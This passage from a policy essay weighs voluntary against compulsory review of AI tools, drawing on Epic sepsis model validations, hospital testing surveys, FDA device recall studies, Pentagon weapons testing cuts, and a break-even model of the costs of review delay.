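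Later work confirmed that the model was weak on average and showed that its performance varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between hospitals reflected real differences, not chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites individual results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, which matches the top of Epic's range.

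Epic's figure for its model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions was more accurate. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.73 from one site, and the same meta-analysis found a pooled AUROC of 0.70. A hospital manager reading the company's figures for the two models could not have known which to trust.

The 2021 findings are out of date because Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. Wong and colleagues found that the new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems. False alarms are still a problem. For every 100 patients with sepsis, the first version would have caught 33 and flagged about 240 patients without it. With the threshold set to catch 60, the second version would flag between about 170 and 400 patients without sepsis, depending on the hospital.

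Defenders of voluntary oversight can claim some of this as a success. Nobody ordered the 2021 study, and a better product followed it, although Epic might have improved the model anyway. But hospitals used the first version on patients for years while its weaknesses were being discovered. The variation between sites also complicates the case for compulsory premarket review. The model had to be tested in each hospital to find out how well it worked there, so a regulator that tested the first version at three favourable hospitals might have approved it.

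### Which hospitals test their own tools

In the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey, hospitals report what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on their own patients' data. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers and found that, among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias (Healthcare Innovation, *Researchers*, 2025). Testing for bias means checking whether a model makes more errors for some groups of patients than for others.

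The figures were higher a year later. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals using predictive AI had tested all or most of their tools for accuracy, up from 63% in 2023 by their count. The share that had tested all or most of them for bias rose from 44% to 57%, and 58% monitored all or most of their tools after installing them. Including hospitals that tested or monitored only a few of their tools raises the 2024 figures to 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for monitoring.

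The averages hide large differences between types of hospital. The table gives the share of each type that had evaluated all or most of its predictive tools in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Non-profit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
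| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Uses Epic's patient records | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another company's records | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The hospitals that tested least did not catch up between 2023 and 2024. Accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in larger systems, but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals and stayed at 59% among critical access hospitals. Fewer patients are exposed to untested tools than these figures might suggest, because only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems.

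These figures probably overstate how much oversight hospitals carry out. One person at each hospital, typically the chief information officer, answered for the whole institution, and no one checked the answers. In 2024, 51% of hospitals responded. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that non-respondents were more often small, rural and independent. Both research teams weighted the results to correct for this, but weighting cannot remove differences that the survey does not record. Some respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%). Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them internally.

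The survey question also covers more than pre-deployment oversight. A test would count whether it came before or after the hospital began using the tool, and whether it was a careful study of 20,000 admissions or a quick look at last month's alerts. Half of the hospitals using predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, and their tests of those models were not independent.

Two teams analysed these surveys in academic journals and drew different conclusions. Nong and colleagues preferred targeted policies, such as connecting hospitals that lack resources with outside experts who could test their tools. Huang and colleagues wanted similar support but also called for stronger regulatory oversight. The lack of progress among independent hospitals supports the emphasis on help. A hospital with no statistician may respond to an order to test by completing the paperwork without properly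 testing the tool, or by switching off a useful tool.

Meanwhile, hospitals have adopted generative AI, which is harder to test than predictive AI. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% in an earlier study of 2024. About a third used it to write discharge summaries, and a similar share to summarise patients' charts for the next shift of nurses. Critical access hospitals, which test their predictive tools less than most, were about as likely as others to adopt it. The questions on local testing in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* covered only predictive AI, so the answers do not show whether anyone checks the summaries for errors.

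### Guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI

Hospitals that want to test their AI tools can turn to voluntary guidance. The Joint Commission is a private non-profit that sets standards for US hospitals and accredits them. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission (2025) said the partners' work would reach more than 80% of US healthcare organisations.

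The Joint Commission and CHAI released their first joint guidance that September. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, describe it as non-binding and list its main subjects, including governance, privacy, data security, safety event reporting, and risk and bias assessment. 24x7's *Joint Commission, CHAI Release Initial Guidance* notes that hospitals should have policies on local validation and monitoring. Hospitals that followed the guidance would fill many of the gaps found in the hospital surveys.

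In 2026 CHAI published detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification for hospitals and health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Certification adds an outside assessor, which the guidance alone did not. But the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the programme certifies an organisation's governance and does not evaluate individual AI products. A hospital with a committee, a written policy and a monitoring plan could earn the certificate and still use a sepsis alarm that misses most cases, at least until its own monitoring exposed the problem.

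This limit is reasonable because an accreditor could hardly test every tool in every hospital, but it means the certificate gives little information about any one product. Certification is also voluntary, and hospitals that already have data specialists and oversight committees are best placed to earn it. Independent hospitals, fewer than half of which test most of their tools, would have to build that capacity first.

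### Model cards and the proposal to drop them

A hospital that cannot run its own test might still read the results of someone else's. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, tried to make that possible in a rule published in January 2024. The rule, known as HTI-1, covers companies that obtain federal certification for their patient-record software. It added new criteria for "decision support interventions", the agency's term for features that help staff make decisions (ONC, 2024).

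When such a company supplies a predictive tool with its certified software, it must give customers a detailed description of the tool, which the agency calls a "model card". The card covers matters such as the tool's purpose, how the developers built it, and how well it performed in any validation. This requirement took effect at the start of 2025. Certification is formally voluntary, but it allows software to qualify for incentives in federal programmes, so large health-record companies have strong reasons to seek it.

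Companies must disclose information about their models in model cards, but the requirement doesn't make them test the models, so a company could comply by reporting that no outsider had validated its model. Even that disclosure would have helped a hospital considering the first Epic sepsis model, because its managers would have known to ask for a trial. The requirement also covers only tools that come with certified record software, and just over half of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had some tools from third-party developers.

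The same agency, now called ASTP/ONC, has proposed to remove all the model card requirements. The change is one of seven revisions to certification criteria in the proposed rule, HTI-5, which would also eliminate 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency argued that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness and that dropping them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. It also wants to reduce costs for software companies.

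The committee that decides whether to buy or switch on a tool is more likely to read the cards than clinicians are. The agency may be right that few clinicians read them, since a nurse responding to an alarm has no time to study validation statistics. But the lack of proven benefit is weak evidence against the cards, because the duty had been in force for only about a year. The agency could have studied which hospitals used the cards before proposing to remove them.

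The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, was still labelled "Proposed Rule" when ASTP/ONC last updated the cited public record in August 2026.

 Until a final rule takes effect, companies with certified software still have a legal duty to supply the cards.

### Can the person using the tool replace the reviewer?

The lighter rules for decision-support software and semi-autonomous weapons are based on the assumption that doctors and officers reliably catch the computer's mistakes. If they did, outside review would add little, and leaving it voluntary would do little harm.

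Experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that human reviewers will reliably catch an AI system's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 46%. Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced group followed bad advice in many cases that they would probably have judged correctly alone.

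Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explaining the computer's reasoning helps clinicians, as the logic of the FDA's exclusion suggests it should. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and adding image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that drop. Both experiments took place away from real patients, where participants had less at stake, and better explanations might help.

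Workload leads staff to make the opposite error and ignore good advice. If only 13% of the patients a sepsis tool flags have sepsis, about seven in eight of a nurse's checks will find no sepsis. It is then understandable for nurses to ignore some alerts to save time for other patients. Soldiers may have even less time to check, like the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado.

Human reviewers can also check only what the software reports, a limit that neither training nor more staff would remove. A clinician can reject a false alarm, but when the first Epic model missed a case, there was no alert to question, though the clinician might still have recognised the illness unaided. An officer who approves a list of targets can strike out a school but cannot see a missile launcher that the program left off.

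Clinicians are still a useful check on the software. They can examine the patient and notice things the software has no data on, and in the mammography experiment the most experienced readers overruled nearly half of the wrong suggestions. But they would do the job better if they knew where the tool tends to fail, which a single user can rarely learn from experience. An outside reviewer with thousands of cases can tell them, and can also test whether people and software work well together, including at the end of a long shift.

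### When voluntary checks work

The hospital surveys suggest, but cannot prove, that voluntary checks work best when someone with power over the organisation makes them a condition of something it wants. Hospitals in larger systems test far more than independent ones, perhaps partly because a head office can order every hospital in the group to do so. The check is then compulsory for the individual hospital, even though the law leaves it voluntary. Money and staff could also explain the difference.

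Accreditation has worked in a similar way for hospital safety in general. No law forces a US hospital to seek Joint Commission accreditation, but a hospital can use it to show that it meets the conditions for payment by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Most hospitals cannot afford to lose that income. The new AI certificate does not help a hospital qualify for such payments. If Medicare or private insurers began to require it, many more hospitals would have a reason to apply, though certification would still not involve testing individual products.

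URAC, another accreditation organisation, was preparing its own programme for healthcare AI in 2025, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (2025). Competition could lower the price of accreditation, but it could also lower the standard if hospitals choose the most lenient assessor, as manufacturers can among Europe's notified bodies.

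Buyers and insurers can impose checks too. A large hospital group could refuse to pay for a sepsis tool until it had passed a trial on the group's own records, and malpractice insurers could charge more to hospitals that skip such trials. These arrangements work only if the buyer or insurer can verify the result and is willing to refuse a deal. A small hospital that depends on one company for its patient record system has little bargaining power, and 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from the company that supplied their record system.

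The Pentagon has more bargaining power than any hospital. It can require access to test data in a contract and withhold payment until the contractor provides it. The Air Force's complaint about opaque proprietary models suggests that it has not always done so. When the department builds a system itself, there is no outside customer to refuse delivery, and the Responsible AI memo leaves the decision to the officials who want the system in use.

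## How much protection does compulsory review give?

The share of dangerous systems that compulsory review stops is roughly the product of three fractions: the share it covers, the share of those in which it finds the fault, and the share of those that someone then fixes or withdraws. For example, a review that covers 80% of dangerous systems, finds the fault in half of them and leads to action in 90% of those cases stops 36%. This calculation leaves out deterrence, where some makers build a better product because they expect a review.

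Compulsory review may miss faults because the law requires too little evidence to reveal them, because it exempts some systems that need checking, or because the reviewing body has too few staff. Each problem needs its own remedy. Hiring more reviewers, for example, does not bring exempt products under review, and extending the law to cover those products helps only if reviewers have time to read the applications.

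### What makers of AI devices had to show

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public summaries for all 903 AI devices on its list at the end of August 2024. Of these, 877 had gone through the 510(k) route, which often requires no study of patients, and only two through premarket approval. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and stated that none had been done for 218 (24%). The summaries for the other 180 did not include this information.

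The kind of study matters too. A retrospective study runs the software on old scans or records, while a prospective study enrols patients and then follows what happens to them. A randomised trial decides by chance which patients receive care with the tool, so a difference in results is probably due to the tool rather than the kind of patient. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised. The summaries did not give the design of the remaining 259. Only 29% of the studies gave information by sex and 23% by age group, so a hospital with mostly elderly patients often cannot tell whether the tool works as well for them.

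Even an accurate tool may not help patients. For example, a sepsis alarm could identify the right people only after their doctors had started treatment. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. In three of those trials, the main measure was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy.

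These counts probably understate how much testing took place. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, some of which they could not read in full, and they did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Companies may have run tests that they never published, and FDA reviewers may have seen data that the summaries omit. The study also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so its figures cannot show that the evidence for AI is unusually thin. Not every device needs a trial that measures survival. For example, a reviewer can judge software that measures the volume of a heart chamber by comparing its measurements with an expert's.

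The 510(k) route is also stricter for some products than for others. Makers of sepsis software must meet special controls the FDA wrote in 2024, but makers of other kinds of software may face no comparable requirement. As Windecker and colleagues point out, FDA rules do not stop a company from using a voluntarily recalled device as the predicate for a new one.

### Which devices makers recalled

If reviewers pass faulty products because the evidence is thin, some of the faults should be found after sale. Two teams have looked for this pattern in recalls.

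*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many of them more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of these, and delayed or lost functions led to 44. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of authorisation, roughly double the rate that earlier research had found for all 510(k) devices. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the FDA had authorised many of the AI devices so recently that any recalls observed by then were bound to be early.

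Recalled devices with no reported clinical validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those tested on past data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, the odds of any recall were still 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if makers recall 4 in every 100 validated devices, an odds ratio of 2.8 implies that they recall about 10 in every 100 of those without reported validation.

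The type of company had an even stronger association with recalls. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues and found a weaker link between clinical evidence and recalls. Makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. Much of this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology product that combined software with a machine and had no other warning signs, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Both estimates were very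 uncertain, ranging from about 1% to 13% with a study and from about 2% to 17% without one.

| | 950-device study | 903-device study |
|---|---|---|
| Recall data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events within a year | Half of recalled devices within 458 days |
| Link with missing evidence | Odds 2.8 times as high with no reported validation (1.6 to 4.7) | Rate 1.39 times as high when the summary did not mention whether there was a study (0.84 to 3.52) |
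| Strongest other link | Publicly traded maker: odds 5.9 times as high (2.4 to 14.6) | Software combined with a machine: rate 4.45 times as high (1.92 to 10.66) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. In the second study, the interval for missing study information includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still count missing information as a risk factor because they accepted any factor with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk under their model. The result for machines is firmer and suggests that some recalls had little to do with AI, since a scanner can also fail because of its wiring or moving parts.

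The two teams worked from largely the same FDA list, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. In *PROACTIVE-AI*, a tool for predicting recalls, the number of patients in a device's clinical trials was the best predictor, but its developers built it on data collected by Lee and colleagues.

### Would stricter review have prevented the recalls?

Both teams conclude that AI devices need better clinical evidence. Their results are consistent with faults getting through review because the evidence was weak, but also with other explanations.

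A device can be recalled without having injured anyone. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes a recall as a company's removal or correction of a product that breaks the rules the FDA enforces. Companies nearly always begin recalls voluntarily, and the correction may be a software update that leaves the device in use. A company that monitors its products closely will find more to correct. This could partly explain the record of the publicly traded companies, which may have more customers to report problems and more staff to investigate them. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that investors press these companies to launch early. Recall data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

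Recall rates are an unreliable measure of how much protection review gives. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed 28,556 devices of every kind that reached the US market between 2008 and 2017. Makers recalled 27% of the devices that had passed premarket approval, the strictest route, but only 11% of those with 510(k) clearance. After allowing for time on the market and medical specialty, the strictly reviewed devices had 2.7 times the rate of recall, and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious kind. The FDA sends the riskiest products, such as heart implants, down the strictest route and often watches them more closely afterwards, so their higher recall rate is not evidence that strict review makes devices dangerous.

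Earlier researchers reached the opposite conclusion by counting differently. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a review of the research up to 2012, 71% of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices with 510(k) clearance. But almost all reviewed devices take this route (99% in the sample that Dubin and colleagues studied), so the 71% figure alone does not show that 510(k) clearance works poorly.

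AI devices are not recalled unusually often either. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* gives a recall rate of 11.4% for devices outside plastic surgery that the FDA cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023, compared with 6.3% for the AI devices. The AI devices had been on sale for less time on average, which makes their rate look better than it is. With only 60 recalled devices in one study and 43 in the other, a few more or fewer recalls could also change the results noticeably.

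A stricter review could have caught some of the faults. Chen and colleagues examined the causes that companies gave for 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design accounted for 42% and device design for another 8%. Design faults are usually present when the maker applies to the FDA, so a thorough examiner has a chance of finding them, although later updates can introduce new ones. Manufacturing mistakes happen after the application. Companies were still investigating the cause of 23% of the recalls.

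Ren and colleagues found that the problems most often reported for recalled devices were cases where staff had not used the software as the maker expected. Tests with typical nurses and doctors can reveal some of these problems before sale, but others depend on how a particular hospital works.

Clinical trials can also miss rare faults. If a fault harms one patient in 1,000, a trial with 500 patients has a 39% chance of including even one such case. About three-quarters of the trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found had no more than 500 participants. A mandatory trial of that size would be much more likely to reveal that a sepsis tool misses half of all cases than that it occasionally fails on a rare type of patient.

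A more convincing study would follow one type of device before and after the FDA raised the standard for it, and count harm to patients instead of recalls. None of these studies did that. They show that many AI devices reached the market with little public clinical evidence, and they give some reason to think such devices are more likely to need correction. They do not estimate how many recalls or deaths a stricter rule would have prevented.

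### Weapons that bypass the independent tester

A rule with high standards gives no protection against products that escape it, as the first Epic sepsis model did. In defence, the main gap is weapons that the armed services buy through a fast-track procedure called the middle tier of acquisition. Congress created it to let the services build prototypes and field new equipment without many of the usual steps.

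The law that requires an independent report before full production covers major acquisition programmes, but it does not explicitly give DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, authority over fast-track efforts. DOT&E can still add these efforts to its oversight list, the programmes whose tests it supervises, and Congress gave it $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to cover more of them. But by February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active fast-track efforts, according to GAO briefing slides reported by Military Times (2026).

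The other 95 or so may still undergo tests, because each armed service has its own test organisation, but they have no examiner from outside the service that wants the weapon. Some of them may be too small to justify DOT&E's attention. But in its 2026 assessment of the Pentagon's costliest weapons, GAO found that more of the largest and most time-consuming programmes were using the fast track than a year earlier.

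DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could choose the fast track to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO did not report that any service had done so for this reason, and a service may just want the weapon sooner. An AI target-recognition system would suit the fast track because its software changes quickly. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track efforts.

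Coverage of other programmes also shrank. DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some removals were harmless because the office had finished testing the weapons or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. One weapon that left the list was a 30,000-pound bunker-busting bomb that had worked as intended when the Air Force dropped 14 on Iranian nuclear sites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. In other cases the office decided its oversight was no longer necessary. GAO's published figures do not show how many of the 92 removals fall into each group, so the drop overstates the loss of protection by an unknown amount.

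### Fewer people to do the testing office's work

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, end its contractor support within seven days and drop every function that the law did not require. Fewer people lost their jobs than the cut in posts suggests, because some posts were vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 106 filled civilian posts, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians in the office before the order.

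In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth justified the change by writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of the best weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year and instructed the acting director to keep meeting the office's legal duties. In November 2025 he defended a wider reform of weapons buying in similar terms: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, a soldier is in more danger without a weapon than with one that has a fault longer testing might have found.

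The decision may have had another motive. Unnamed sources told Defense News that it was prompted at least partly by the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, President Trump's proposed missile-defence system (Albon, 2025, *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*). The memo does not mention Golden Dome.

The office regained some posts and had 45 by January 2026, according to GAO. The number of listed programmes per post gives a rough idea of the workload. There were about two for each authorised civilian post before the cuts, almost six with 30 posts and the shortened list, and nearly four with 45 posts. These ratios include administrative staff but not military personnel or contractors, so they show only the direction and approximate size of the change.

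GAO concluded in a June 2026 report that the reorganisation had reduced the office's capacity for oversight, although it had streamlined some processes. Staff who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they had more programmes to cover, or had to cover types of weapon they knew too little about. One area that lacked expertise was electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radar. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

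GAO found a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. The staff believed the risk had increased. They had seen colleagues dismissed and may have been inclined to think the cuts harmful, but they were also best placed to know which tests they could no longer follow. Undocumented faults are hard to find, so the lack of known cases a year after the cuts is weak evidence either way. The Pentagon has not published evidence for its own view. Congress had asked for an analysis of how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and had still not submitted it by May 2026.

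The testing office has also become less visible. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The department called this "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture", according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has republished the reports. The concern that an enemy could read about a weapon's weaknesses is reasonable in principle, but the law already allows the office to keep sensitive details in a classified version and requires an unclassified one for Congress. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that two senior Democrats on the armed services committees had demanded an explanation. Because the Director cannot block a weapon, the office's influence depends heavily on who reads its findings.

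### Faults that testers found

The case for keeping such an office depends on what its tests find. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives its verdicts on weapons for the year to September 2025 and for the nine years before. A weapon is "effective" if a unit can use it to carry out its mission, "suitable" if it is reliable, available and safe enough for troops to use, and "survivable" if it can withstand attack, including cyberattack.

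| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The numbers for 2025 are too small to show a trend, and most of that year had passed before the cuts. Over the longer record, which is more informative, testers found that nearly half of the weapons were not fully effective and more than half were not fully suitable. Many of these weapons had passed earlier tests by their makers and the services. DOT&E lists immature software, poor reliability, weak defences against cyberattack and controls that operators find hard to use among the common faults. All of these could affect a target-recognition drone.

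The Sergeant York gun is still the clearest example of operational testing that kept a bad weapon from the troops. Recent cases are less clear. DOT&E reported that the US military had received no combat-capable F-35 fighters in the newest configuration through September 2025. Unstable software had limited the aircraft to training and testing, according to Aviation News' *Pentagon Report Reveals Zero Combat-Capable TR-3 F-35s Delivered Amid Software Stagnation*. The problem became known before pilots had to rely on the new aircraft in combat, but after the military had taken delivery of them.

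The Navy deployed its Next Generation Jammer, a pod that an aircraft carries to disrupt enemy radar, before testers had reached a verdict. After tests in fiscal 2024, DOT&E still saw reliability problems, now mainly in the software, and could not say whether the jammer was effective or suitable. Defense Daily reported at the same time that the first unit to deploy with it was satisfied so far. Those crews may have been right, but they did not know how the jammer would perform in conditions they had not yet met.

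Early fielding also weakens the tests. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E found testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Testing fell short partly because some weapons had gone to troops before any operational testing, and some tested versions differed from those in the field. A compulsory test of the wrong version of a target-recognition program would meet the schedule but reveal little about the software soldiers use.

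### Weak compulsory checks and strong voluntary ones

A rigorous voluntary test can protect more people than a weak compulsory one. Suppose that 20 new sepsis tools are dangerous. A compulsory review covers all 20 but identifies only 30% of them, so it keeps six off the market. A voluntary trial identifies 90% of the dangerous tools that enter it. If the makers of ten of these tools take part, and hospitals refuse every tool that fails, the trial keeps nine out of use.

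In this example, the voluntary trial does better than the weak compulsory review only if enough makers of dangerous tools enter it and hospitals act on the results. A company that suspects a fault in its product has good reason to avoid a demanding trial. If only four dangerous tools are entered, the trial stops three or four, fewer than the compulsory review. Even if ten are entered, hospitals that refuse only two-thirds of those that fail will keep out six, no more than the compulsory review.

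FDA clearance comes before sale, but for many AI devices it has required little evidence from patients. Independent studies of Epic's two sepsis models were more informative than many FDA summaries, but they came after hospitals had adopted the tools. Weak compulsory review may even do some harm, if a hospital treats clearance as proof that a tool will work on its own wards and skips a local trial that would have given better evidence.

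Compulsory review also produces data on safety problems. Researchers could calculate recall rates for AI devices because the law requires companies to register their products and report serious problems. Nobody can do the same for decision-support software outside the legal definition of a device, because there is no official list of such products. The low recall rates of reviewed devices therefore cannot show whether they are safer or less safe than the unreviewed software in the same hospital.

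Legal duties also tend to survive hostile or indifferent leaders better than guidance does, though not unharmed. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division and its testing office were both left with far fewer people than their work required. But the department could redefine Responsible AI in a strategy document, whereas it needed a new law to remove the testing office Director's report on major weapons. When the office was cut, Congress therefore had a specific legal duty that it could defend. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The two critics of the cuts who wrote the letter argue that the department is not meeting that requirement.

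## What does waiting for review cost patients?

Mandatory review delays every product it covers, including the ones that work. Economists studying medicines and devices have tried to weigh the harm this delay does to patients against the harm review prevents, and companies now make similar arguments about medical AI.

### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can approve a harmful or useless product, which statisticians call a Type I error, or hold back a useful one, a Type II error. Permanently refusing a useful product is the extreme case, but a delay does the same damage while it lasts.

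People notice the harm from approving a dangerous device far more often than the harm from delaying a good one. When an approved device injures patients, doctors report the injuries, lawyers look for victims and newspapers print their names. The deaths of patients who needed a device still stuck in review look like ordinary deaths from their disease, and their families rarely learn that anything could have helped. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market group, describes these patients as buried in an "invisible graveyard".

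Officials can therefore expect more blame for a bad approval than for a slow one. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 article on drug regulation, quotes an FDA commissioner who said that Congress had held too many hearings on bad approvals to count. The commissioner could not find one on a failure to approve a drug. But companies press for faster approval, because they lose sales every month they wait. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that industry's influence on the FDA was 1,000 times stronger than that of consumer groups. The hidden victims of delay are a reason to measure its harm carefully, but they don't prove that the FDA is too cautious overall.

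### A break-even rule

A simple rule can compare the harm that a review prevents with the benefit that it delays. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that a new tool is harmful;
- *d* is the chance that the review catches a harmful tool;
- *h* is the harm that a bad tool does in a year;
- *b* is the benefit that a good tool brings in a year, in the same units as *h*, such as lives;
- *T* is the number of years a bad tool would stay in use;
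- *t* is the length of the delay in years.

On average, the review prevents *p·d·h·T* of harm and deprives patients of (1 − *p*)*·b·t* of benefit. The review is worth doing when the first amount is larger.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good tool provides a benefit of *b* in a year and a harmful one does three times as much harm. If 10% of new tools are harmful and a six-month review catches 70% of those, the average benefit lost per new tool is 0.9 × 0.5*b*, or 0.45*b*. The average harm prevented is 0.1 × 0.7 × 3*b*, or 0.21*b*, for each year that a harmful tool would have stayed in use.

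| Years a bad tool would stay in use | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42*b* | 0.45*b* | No, narrowly |
| 3 | 0.63*b* | 0.45*b* | Yes |

With these numbers, the review breaks even if a bad tool would otherwise stay in use for a little over two years. Hospitals that detected bad tools within months would lose more from the review than they gained. The history of the first Epic sepsis model suggests that detection can take much longer than that. The result is also sensitive to the share of bad tools, which nobody knows well. If 20% of tools were harmful, the review would prevent harm of 0.84*b* at two years, against a loss of only 0.40*b*.

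Reviewers also reject some good tools. Suppose they reject 5% of them, and each rejected tool would have helped patients for five years. The expected loss then rises from 0.45*b* to about 0.65*b*, so the review no longer benefits patients overall, even when a bad tool would stay in use for three years.

A worthwhile review can also go on too long, because extending it is justified only if the extra months make it much more likely to catch a bad tool. If a second six months raised the chance of catching one from 70% to 80%, it would prevent a further 0.09*b* of harm at three years but delay another 0.45*b* of benefit.

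The rule leaves out the cost of the review, the products companies never develop because of that cost, and the improvements they make because they expect a review. It also assumes that a bad tool that passes review stays in use as long as it would have without one.

### Medicines that companies did not develop

The products that companies abandon because of review may be the greatest loss to patients, and they are the hardest to count. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to count them for the 1962 law that required drug companies to prove that their products worked. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

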